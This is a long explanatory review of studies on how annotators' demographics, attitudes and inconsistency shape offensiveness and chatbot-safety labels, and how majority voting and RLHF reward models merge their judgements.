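It is hard to tell a group's view from one person's when each item has only a few labels. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more labels per item. Their annotators read conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and judged the chatbot's last reply. For one set of 350 conversations, they aimed for equal numbers of American annotators in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They removed 19 annotators for careless work, leaving 104 who had each labelled every conversation. An annotator's overall label was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems.

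Labels also differed by job. The company's safety experts disagreed with the majority of annotators on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe.

In one conversation, a person suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the person got back. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 White annotators and 70% of the 23 Black annotators judged it unsafe. They suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Because the groups are small, the 34-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration. If these percentages are right, a pool of only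 White annotators like these would label the reply unsafe 36% of the time, compared with 53% for an equal mix of White and Black annotators.

Across all the conversations, race alone had no clear effect, and gender alone had only a moderate one. Differences were clearer between combinations of the two. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to call a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely. Comparing annotators by race alone can miss such differences because they can cancel out in each group's average. Suppose women in one ethnic group call 30% of conversations unsafe and men 10%, while in another group the figures are reversed. With equal numbers of men and women, both groups average 20%.

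The estimated chance that an Indigenous annotator would call a conversation unsafe also rose with its severity, from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for those they considered extreme. For White annotators, the chance rose by 11 percentage points.

These findings are less secure than the 101,286 labels might suggest. Only ten annotators were Indigenous, and dividing 252 people by race, gender, age and education leaves many small groups in which a difference could arise by chance. Including combinations of these traits in the model also barely improved its predictions. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but contradicts itself on whether older annotators were more or less likely to say "unsafe".

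### Countries and moral values

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 4,309 annotators in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each annotator judged how offensive a few dozen comments were, from a set of 4,554 in English. The annotators also filled in a questionnaire about six moral values, including Care (not hurting others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

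*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences in these labels between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions in its main analysis. On a scale of 0 to 4, the average label was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the region around China. The largest gap is about 0.29 standard deviations of a single label. Differences between regions remained after adjusting for age, gender or social status, and among annotators who had received a definition of extremely offensive language.

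The results for China were unusual. Its average was below 0.6, and more than two thirds of its annotators were aged 30 to 50, a larger share than in any other country. These results might reflect norms in China or just the people on that survey panel. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

Care and Purity accounted for part of the differences between regions. Annotators whose Care score was one point above their country's average gave offensiveness ratings 0.14 points higher. The estimate for the country's average Care score was nearly twice as large, at 0.27, but it was very imprecise because there were only 21 countries. Its p-value of 0.087 implies a 95% range from about −0.04 to 0.58. The effect of the country average was therefore not significant, but these estimates don't quite support the conclusion by Davani and colleagues that individual values matter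 more than national ones. Stronger evidence for the importance of individual differences is that country and region together accounted for less than 4% of the variance in the labels.

Comments about social groups divided the regions most. The dataset paper cites a complaint about transgender athletes, which the majority in four regions found offensive and the majority in the other four did not. But some of these majorities may rest on as few as three people. If half of the people in every region found a comment offensive, the eight majorities would still split four against four by chance 27% of the time.

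The dataset is also missing a larger share of labels from some groups of annotators than from others. Annotators could say that they didn't understand a comment, and the researchers left those answers out. Annotators in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. People aged 50 or over also gave it more often than younger people. All the annotators said they read English well, so they may not be typical of their countries.

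### From labels to model scores

Goyal and colleagues also trained a separate BERT model on each pool's labels. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a test of hate speech detection | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
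| News comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ model was best on the first two tests and worst on the third. Each test has its own labels, so a higher score means closer agreement with whoever supplied them. There was only one model for each pool, so some of the differences could also come from randomness in training.

The models sometimes gave the same comment very different scores. In one of the cases where they differed most, the commenter supported LGBT people and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control model gave this comment a toxicity score of 0.520, and the LGBTQ model gave it 0.115. A site using the control model with a cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged it.

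Sap and colleagues looked for similar effects in Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and they called the analysis a pilot study. They suggest that the tool underestimated the toxicity of anti-Black posts, as the annotators high in racist beliefs did, but a correlation can't show this because it would stay the same if every score were 0.2 higher. The correlations show only that the tool ordered the posts a little more like those annotators than like the other group, and both correlations were weak.

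The scores in these studies are out of date, since BERT dates from 2018 and much larger language models have replaced it for many uses. The studies are still evidence that differences between annotators can carry over into a model, but they don't show how large the effect is in a model from 2026.

### Why attitudes often predict labels better

The comparison between attitudes and race in Sap and colleagues' first study somewhat favors attitudes, because attitudes had a graded scale while race had two categories, and a two-way split loses information. If racist beliefs follow a bell curve, dividing annotators at the median into "high" and "low" would weaken the correlation with offensiveness ratings from −0.51 to about −0.41, which is still far stronger than the 0.15 that race would have with equal numbers of Black and White annotators.

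People in the same group often disagree about what is offensive. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, argues that comparing a targeted group with outsiders misses the range of views inside the group. Someone's race or gender is therefore only a rough guide to what they think of a slur. Their answer to a question about offensive speech is much closer to the judgement they make when labelling.

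That closeness also limits what attitudes can explain. If growing up Black in the United States affects how much harm someone sees in hate speech, and that belief affects the labels they give, then comparing only people with the same belief removes part of the effect of race, as in the blood pressure example. Group membership can also matter by itself. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) linked ethnicity to polarised labels in all but one of the datasets tested, although the effect of age varied.

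Neither kind of characteristic matters for every task. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) review research on disagreement between annotators and find that sociodemographics do not consistently explain labels on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. They also cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, so part of the disagreement between two people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

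A developer who wants a varied pool of annotators to judge offensive posts therefore has reason to ask about their attitudes as well as their age, gender and race. A pool can match the population on all three demographic traits and still contain too few conservatives, or too few people who worry about hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* found only three datasets that reported their annotators' political leanings, so anyone reusing an existing dataset will rarely be able to check for such gaps.

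## How much of the disagreement group membership explains

Two groups of annotators can differ clearly on average even when knowing an annotator's group barely helps predict that person's label. Studies of annotators often fail to distinguish these two findings, which causes much of the dispute about whether sociodemographics "matter".

### Three parts of a label

Any label can be written as a sum:

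label = item baseline + group deviation + personal remainder

The item baseline is the average label the whole population would give the item. The group deviation is the difference between a group's average label for that item and the baseline. The personal remainder is the difference between one person's label and their group's average.

Suppose 55% of one group and 65% of another group of the same size call a chatbot's reply unsafe. If "unsafe" is scored as 1 and "safe" as 0, the baseline is 0.60 and the group deviations are −0.05 and +0.05. The variance of all the labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the variance of the group deviations is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 0.0025/0.24, or about 1%, of the variance in the labels.

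With 1,000 people from each group, the ten-point gap would be more than four times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the averages differ. But the best guess for any one person in either group is still "unsafe", so knowing the person's group doesn't reduce the 40% error rate.

Even a much larger gap leaves most of the disagreement inside the groups. In the conversation about the lynching tree, 36% of White annotators and 70% of Black annotators called the reply unsafe. If the groups were equally large, the baseline would be 0.53 and the deviations ±0.17, so the group would explain 0.17²/0.249, or 11.6%, of the variance. Knowing the group would still help predict an annotator's answer. Without it, the best guess is "unsafe" for everyone, which is wrong 47% of the time. Guessing "safe" for White annotators and "unsafe" for Black annotators is wrong 33% of the time. A share of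 variance can make a gap seem less important than it is, because the share grows roughly with the square of the gap.

### Group effects that disappear

It can be hard to tell whether the groups' average ratings differ, even with thousands of labels. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 Americans to rate 50 Reddit comments each for offensiveness, from 1 to 5. The annotators matched the US population by sex, age and race, and their ratings are part of the POPQUORN dataset. Men and women did not differ significantly, but several racial and age groups did. For example, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators, the comparison group.

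The regression behind these results had a random intercept for each comment but none for each annotator. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, ran it again both ways:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error, comment intercepts only | Standard error, comment and annotator intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian annotators | +0.18 to +0.19 | 0.045 | 0.160 |
| Hispanic and Asian annotators | −0.40 to −0.41 | 0.078 | 0.279 |
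| Non-binary annotators and men | −0.23 | 0.060 | 0.215 |
| Women and men | −0.01 to −0.02 | 0.020 | 0.072 |

Adding annotator intercepts hardly changed the estimated differences, but it made the standard errors about 3.5 times as large, and no effect remained significant. Without the intercepts, the regression had treated each person's 50 ratings as 50 independent pieces of evidence about their group. The design effect formula implies that the 13,036 ratings held only about as much information for comparing groups as 1,000 independent ones. It also implies that stable differences in strictness between individuals make up about 24% of the variance left after adjusting for comments and demographics.

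The groups may still differ. The 95% interval for the gap between Black and Asian annotators runs from −0.13 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of half a point.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with offensiveness scores that the comments already had from an earlier project. The earlier scores had a correlation of 0.66 with White annotators' average ratings but only about 0.4 with those of Black and Asian annotators, so Pei and Jurgens inferred that the earlier annotators were probably White. However, a sample that mirrors the United States has about six White annotators per comment and only about one Black annotator, and the average of six ratings is much less noisy than one. Agreement between annotators in this dataset was 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect. At that level, going from six ratings to one would by itself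 lower a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.42.

### Who reacts to what

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis covered four datasets of harmful language, with more than 205,000 labels. The models included up to 19 annotator characteristics, more than 300 features of the wording, and interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another. Every model had random intercepts for both annotators and items.

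No annotator characteristic had an effect on its own in POPQUORN or in Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset of social media comments. Most of the remaining effects concerned wording, such as the number of hateful words in a comment, but some interactions involving annotator characteristics also remained. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. In Measuring Hate Speech, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among strong conservatives and higher ratings among strong liberals.

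For D3CODE, the dataset from 21 countries, the researchers randomly split the annotators into two halves with similar backgrounds, both of which had judged the same comments. About half of the effects appeared in both. Care, the moral value of not hurting others, was the only annotator characteristic with an effect of its own in both halves. A fair number of apparent group patterns would therefore probably disappear in new labels from similar people.

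In the fourth dataset, the only annotator characteristics that had an independent effect in all three subsets examined were attitudes to the comment itself: whether the annotator was fine with seeing it and whether they thought it should be removed. These are nearly the same question as whether the comment is toxic, so the answers predict the label well but do little to explain it.

Maurer and colleagues describe their method as "quite a conservative approach". It shrinks small and uncertain effects strongly towards zero, then counts an effect only if its 90% interval excludes zero, so it can miss real but modest differences. The rerun of the POPQUORN regression did not use this shrinkage, so the annotator intercepts alone were enough to make the effects in the table lose their significance.

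The surviving interactions may be less reliable than they look. Some people react more strongly to slurs than others for personal reasons, and a random intercept captures only a person's general strictness, not that reaction. Modeling that reaction requires a random slope, a separate adjustment for how each person responds to a feature of the wording, but the researchers left slopes out because the computation was infeasible. The 262 people in POPQUORN provide only 262 personal reactions to hateful words, so treating their 13,036 ratings as independent evidence about the interaction between age and hateful words again ignores the correlation between one person's ratings. The researchers admit that one interaction was an accident, because comments full of slang, misspellings and foreign characters happened to go to more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

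### Small for one person, larger in an average

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation among labels for the same item is associated with each demographic characteristic of the annotators. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of this variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES, the set of chatbot conversations. Two annotators agreed 63% to 71% of the time overall, and at most 3.1 percentage points more often if they came from the same group.

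That last figure is small but compatible with sizeable gaps between groups. If a share p₁ of one group and a share p₂ of another, equally large group answer "offensive", same-group pairs agree more often than mixed pairs by exactly (p₁ − p₂)². Rates of 55% and 65% therefore raise agreement by only one percentage point, and an increase of 3.1 points corresponds to a typical gap of about 18 points between the groups' rates.

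The researchers then had language models predict labels with and without the annotator's profile. For models given only instructions and no extra training, accuracy on individual labels (averaged over the two answers) was 58.7% without profiles and 58.9% with them. Profiles more clearly improved predictions of the share of people who would find an item offensive. The mean squared error of these predictions fell from 0.263 to 0.230 for groups and from 0.191 to 0.132 for the whole set of annotators. Asking the models to reason explicitly about the profile gave similar or slightly better results for the whole set.

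Their explanation is that averaging removes the personal remainder. Let p be what the item and the group together predict for an annotator, and σ² the variance of the remainder. If n annotators' remainders are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If the predictions are also unrelated to the remainders, the expected squared error for an average is

E[(average prediction − average label)²] = E[(average prediction − average p)²] + σ²/n

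Better knowledge of groups can reduce only the first term. For one person, the second term swamps it. In the example with rates of 55% and 65%, someone could predict 60% for every annotator, or use each group's own rate. These are the squared errors when all the annotators in an average come from the same group:

| Annotators in the average | Predicting 60% for everyone | Using the group's rate | Reduction |
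|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2400 | 0.2375 | 1% |
| 25 | 0.0120 | 0.0095 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.0024 | 51% |

The error falls by 0.0025 in every row. Group membership is no more informative about 100 people than about one, but its effect is easier to see with 100 because there is less noise.

This explains why predictions of group averages improve, but not why predictions of the whole population's average do. Group deviations cancel out in the population average, so predicting 60% for everyone is already right. The improvement must have another source, and Wang and colleagues found one in the models without profiles, which overestimated consensus. These models predicted that less than 10% of people would object to an item for 37% of the items, when this was true of only 17%. With profiles, the models predicted this for about 26% of the items.

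Simple arithmetic probably also lowered the squared error for the population. A model that is given only the post and always picks its most likely answer must predict the same answer for every annotator, so its predicted share of "yes" answers is either 0% or 100%. With profiles, its answers can vary, and even badly chosen variation may bring the prediction closer to a true share of, say, 40%. The models with extra training did pick their most likely answer, and profiles hardly changed how often they matched the majority (68.4% without profiles, 67.3% or 68.6% with them). The lower squared error is therefore weak evidence that the models captured how the groups differ.

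In a harder test, models had to predict which items a group would find more or less offensive than its general tendency implied. The untrained models did better than chance when they reasoned about the profiles, but by less than four percentage points.

### The charge of an ecological fallacy

If groups explain so little about individuals, a system that guesses how someone would label a comment from their age and gender is unlikely to be accurate. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. The baseline model had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second model added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, and a third did the same but assigned annotators to groups at random. The model with real groups did no better than the one with random groups. For women, the F1 scores were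 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups.

They avoid accusing earlier studies of the ecological fallacy. They also note that their own test is limited because the baseline had already learned from each person's labels, so it had less to gain from knowing the person's group.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, trained the language model Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators across five tasks. When the same people appeared in training and testing, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the predictions of their labels, and adding an identification number for each person improved them much more. For people who were absent from training, neither made a noticeable difference.

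The reason seems to be that a detailed profile can identify an individual annotator. In the test with familiar annotators, the profile helped most with people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data, and gave no consistent benefit for people who shared a common profile. The model had apparently learned the habits of specific individuals with rare profiles rather than anything general about people like them.

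Orlikowski and colleagues themselves mention a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse. Failure to predict individuals is also weak evidence against group differences, as the worked example shows. With rates of 55% and 65%, the most accurate prediction is "unsafe" for everyone in both groups, so adding group membership to a model could not improve its accuracy.

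Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, argue that how much group membership explains depends on the data. They randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset into training and test sets 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new annotators. Annotators' demographic profiles helped most when annotators mostly agreed in the training set and often disagreed in the test set. They suggest that agreement in the training set makes it easier to learn which labels go with which group, while disagreement in the test set leaves more for the profiles to explain.

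In one favourable case, real profiles raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 out of 100, while shuffled profiles lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable case, the AUC was 90.4 with or without profiles. Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses the profile mainly when the prediction from the text alone is uncertain. This added 0.2 to 0.3 points over the text alone on Measuring Hate Speech, and 2.3 to 4.2 on POPQUORN. That real profiles helped where shuffled ones did not is good evidence that some of the signal is real, but the gains are mostly small.

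Guessing an individual's label from a group average risks the ecological fallacy, but predicting that a pool with few Black annotators will give certain comments lower average ratings does not, because that prediction is about an average. A pool's make-up can therefore matter even if demographic profiles predict individual labels poorly.

### What the remainder contains

The personal remainder includes at least how strict someone is in general, what they think of the particular item, and inconsistency, the part that would change if they answered again. Annotator intercepts capture general strictness, but the other two can't be separated when each person labels each item only once.

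*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two kinds of mistake with examples of people checking facts. One person twice rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, which points to a lack of medical knowledge. Another first accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it, perhaps from tiredness. The two kinds of mistake would look identical if each person had answered only once.

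Annotators' inconsistency with their own earlier answers could explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, two annotators gave different answers 29% to 37% of the time. If annotators also contradicted themselves 25% of the time, the rate Xu and Jurgens cite, inconsistency would account for 68% to 86% of that disagreement. This estimate is rough because the 25% comes from other tasks.

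Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency in two datasets of the kind that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. In one, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated from 0 to 100. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, though this figure comes from only three pairs of prompts.

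The researchers argue that many such answers don't reflect preferences. Some people have no opinion about a greeting but must still enter a number, while others form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Among 44 conflicting ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM, they attributed 25 to having no opinion and 14 to views formed on the spot. These are judgements about what people were thinking, and someone who wasn't paying attention could produce the same ratings. The researchers reply that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

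Removing the more inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half had rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency, but the scale may partly explain the difference. If someone rates almost every prompt between 90 and 100, their ratings will rarely differ by 15 points, whereas the ratings of someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. Filtering by consistency could therefore remove people with moderate views. Removing the same number of people at random would also reverse some close verdicts.

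Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in people's labels. If that holds elsewhere, inconsistency doesn't create group differences, but it lowers the share of the variation they explain. For example, if inconsistency makes up half of the variation in an item's labels, a characteristic that explains 6.2% of all the variation explains 12.4% of the half that would remain if people labeled the item again.

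### How many annotators an item needs, and which ones

The number of annotators needed depends on the size of the gap a developer wants to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a gap between 36% and 70% on a single item requires about 30 annotators from each group, while a gap between 55% and 65% requires about 370 from each. POPQUORN has an average of 8.7 labels per comment and D3CODE about 32, too few to detect an ordinary group difference on one comment. Researchers can detect such differences only by combining many comments of the same kind, which is why the interactions with wording matter.

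The mix of annotators can matter even when there are few labels per item. Suppose a pool takes 80% of its annotators from the group with a 36% rate of "unsafe" labels and 20% from the group with a 70% rate, although the population is evenly divided. The expected share of "unsafe" labels is then 43% instead of 53%. With ten annotators, the standard error is about 16 points, so chance is a bigger problem than the mix for any single item. But if different people label different items, the chance errors largely cancel over thousands of items, while the ten-point error recurs on every item of that kind and a model trained on the labels would learn it.

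Not every item needs a large or varied group of annotators. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unclear items from clear ones that people judge differently. A plan to "take out" a "bitch" may mean harming a woman or walking a dog, and context would help more than asking another 50 people. "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether it is hate speech, so more annotators would help. A single overall label may be enough for an open call to exclude a group from society. Maurer and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating effort, for example by having many women of different backgrounds label comments with slurs against women.

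A developer could start with a few labels per item and collect more where people disagree, but agreement among a few annotators is weak evidence of agreement in the population. If 55% of the population would call a comment offensive, five random annotators would all do so about 5% of the time. And if the first five all come from one group, their agreement can hide a split between groups, as with the comment about a white man who shot two police officers. The first few annotators should therefore include people from any group the comment is about. Having some annotators label a few items twice, some time apart, would also show how much of the disagreement comes from individuals being inconsistent. Adding more annotators can't show this if each labels an item only once.

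## What happens when many annotators' labels are merged into one

Developers who collect several labels for each item usually merge them into one gold label, which they treat as the truth. Many release only the gold labels. The merging rule affects whose judgement a model learns, even when the annotator pool matches the population exactly.

### Three merging rules and their premise

Under majority vote, the gold label is the answer that most of the item's annotators gave. Averaging keeps more detail. If two of five annotators call a comment offensive, its score is 0.4. But a developer who counts every score above 0.5 as offensive gets the same labels as a majority vote. On a rating scale, the average can also be a rating nobody gave, as when ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3.

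A third rule, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, gives more weight to reliable annotators. It works without any known right answers:

1. Take the majority's answer for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with those guesses.
3. Merge the labels again, giving more weight to annotators with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

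In a simplified version with two equally common labels and a single accuracy q for each annotator, an annotator's vote has the weight ln(q/(1 − q)). The weight is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time, 0.4 for someone who is right 60%, and 0 for someone who is right half the time.

When used to find the truth, all three rules assume that each item has one true label and that annotators make errors independently. If that holds and every annotator is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 101 is right more than 99.9% of the time. But Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, argue that for tasks such as detecting hate speech there is often no single right answer.

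### How a vote erases a minority view

Suppose a pool is 70% group A and 30% group B, and that 20% of A and 90% of B find a certain comment offensive. A random annotator then calls it offensive with probability 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%. The gold label depends on how many annotators vote:

| Annotators who vote | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the gold label is "offensive" | 41% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 3% |

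Adding annotators makes the gold label more stable but less likely to reflect B's view. A majority vote among three annotators from B alone would have labeled the comment offensive 97% of the time. The calculation is the same as for a factual question that 59% of people get right, because the vote count is the same whether the other 41% made a mistake or see the comment differently.

The labels in this example are i.i.d. draws from the 70/30 mixture, so the problem comes from the developer's merging of the labels, not from the sampling. A random person has a 41% chance of calling the comment offensive, but a gold label merged from 101 annotators has a 3% chance of being "offensive". A model trained on such gold labels learns a different relation between comments and labels than the one that holds among its users, which is a concept shift.

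Small panels preserve more of B's view but make the labels erratic. Two identical comments, each judged by its own panel of three, would get different gold labels 46% of the time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) warn in *Dealing with Disagreements* that such inconsistencies add noise to training, although each annotator may have been consistent.

Weighting annotators by reliability can make things worse for B. Suppose 70 annotators from A and 30 from B label 1,000 comments. Half the comments are easy, and each annotator labels them correctly 90% of the time. The other half are like the comment above, and the majority almost always calls them "not offensive". Annotators from A then agree with the majority on about 85% of all comments, which gives them a weight of 1.7. Those from B agree on about 50%, the same as if they had tossed a coin, so their weight is zero.

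### Whose labels survive merging

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared individual annotators' labels with the majority label in eight tasks from three datasets. They measured the agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Of the 82 annotators who labeled Reddit comments for disgust, 27 had a kappa below 0.3. So did more than 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether texts were positive or negative.

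Some of these annotators may have been careless, or may have labelled too few comments for a reliable estimate. Six of the 82 supplied fewer than 100 labels each to the training data, and annotators used each emotion label on only a few per cent of comments, so one or two unusual choices could change an annotator's kappa considerably.

Only the sentiment dataset recorded annotators' sociodemographics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black annotators 0.37. Prabhakaran and colleagues report this gap as significant (p = 0.03), but their test used about 2,390 scores, more than there were annotators, so it probably counted some people more than once. With one score per person, the gap might not be significant. The variation within each group was also about five times as large as the gap. Agreement with the majority label did not differ significantly between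 men and women, or among conservatives, moderates and liberals.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, goes much further and calls majority vote a "primary site of demographic discrimination" that typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The worked example shows how this could happen, but the measured gap by race is small and uncertain, and the same data show no clear gap by gender. Which group is outvoted depends on who is in the pool and which items the groups disagree about.

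### The line between hateful and offensive

HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three annotators as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of those (43%), they were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". The researchers take this as a sign that people draw the line between the two in different places.

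The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions. Those who chose different labels for these 405 posts highlighted much the same words as those who agreed, and some highlighted exactly the same words, which suggests that they had not misread the posts. Still, in the other 57% of splits, at least one annotator considered the post normal, so most disagreements were not just between "hateful" and "offensive". Offensive posts split most often (68%, compared with 51% of hateful and 36% of normal ones), perhaps because "offensive" lies between the other two categories.

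Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT in three ways and compared its answers with the majority label:

| What the model learned from | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, split posts | Average confidence when wrong at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| The share of annotators choosing each label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Each annotator's own labels, with separate outputs | 83% | 55% | 50% |

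They conclude that changes to training can't recover the information lost in the majority vote, and that developers must change how they collect labels. The confidence figures support part of this, since the model trained on majority labels had higher confidence in its wrong answers. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among panels of three that split, the majority chooses "hateful" exactly 60% of the time, so even a model given the true percentages could match the majority at most 60% of the time. Much of the 22-point drop could therefore reflect unreliable gold labels.

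The researchers acknowledge that three annotators per post are too few to separate differences in values from noise, and that HateXplain lacks the sociodemographic data needed to look for group patterns. They also tested only one dataset and one type of model. The third version averaged the annotators' outputs at the end, which merges the views again.

### From votes to chatbot rewards

Developers merge judgements when they train chatbots, too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two replies to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to give each reply a score, and developers train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

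P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Here u(a) and u(b) are the replies' scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. A reply has the same score whoever judges it, so the model can represent differences between annotators only as randomness.

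Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ, the scores rank replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means the average share of people who prefer a reply to each alternative. The result assumes unlimited data and that every pair of replies is equally likely to come up. In the best-fitting model, each reply's predicted average share equals its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps scores finite. Higher scores always go with higher predicted shares, so the scores and the Borda count rank replies in the same order.

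Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies a, b, c, and 40% rank them b, c, a:

| Reply | Preferred to a | Preferred to b | Preferred to c | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives b the highest score, and its fitted scores imply that about 58% of people prefer b to a, when only 40% do. The Borda count can therefore fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that training can build in this voting rule even when developers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

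There is a case for choosing b, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank a last. The influence of c, which nobody ranks first, is harder to justify. Without c in the comparisons, a would beat b by 60% to 40%, so the outcome depends on which other replies the developers include. Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer a falsely rank b last, b's count falls to 40%, c's rises to 50%, and a wins with 60%.

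Comparisons record which reply someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If including the information lowers the benefit by one point for 80% of customers and raises it by ten points for the other 20%, it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but a reward model would learn to leave it out. No method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. The reward model does rank replies by average benefit if people's departures from the average are i.i.d. across replies and a mild further condition holds. The departures are not i.i.d. here because people differ much more about the grants than about ordinary advice.

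Checking for such effects requires data on who made each choice. PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings, covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Hidden Consensus* that PRISM shows preferences are subjective and depend on context.

Chua and colleagues ran a much smaller study in which 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply, so picking a single winner would discard a reply that most people found acceptable. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 81% of prompts would have had more than one reply with majority support. The result is therefore little evidence for the link the researchers draw to Malaysia's cultural diversity, but it does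 show that asking which reply is best is different from asking which replies are acceptable.

One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. This example needs no vote, because a reply that explains both dates would serve everyone.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

The smallest change is to train on label distributions, the shares of annotators who chose each label. If one of three annotators calls a comment offensive, the target is 33% offensive instead of "not offensive". The training penalty is lowest when the model's predicted shares match the observed ones. This takes almost no extra work if the separate labels still exist. A share from three annotators is very rough, but the errors tend to cancel over many similar comments. The distribution does not record who disagreed,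 however. If 70% of annotators are from group A and 30% from group B, a comment that offends 20% of A and 90% of B has the same distribution as one that offends 41% of each group.

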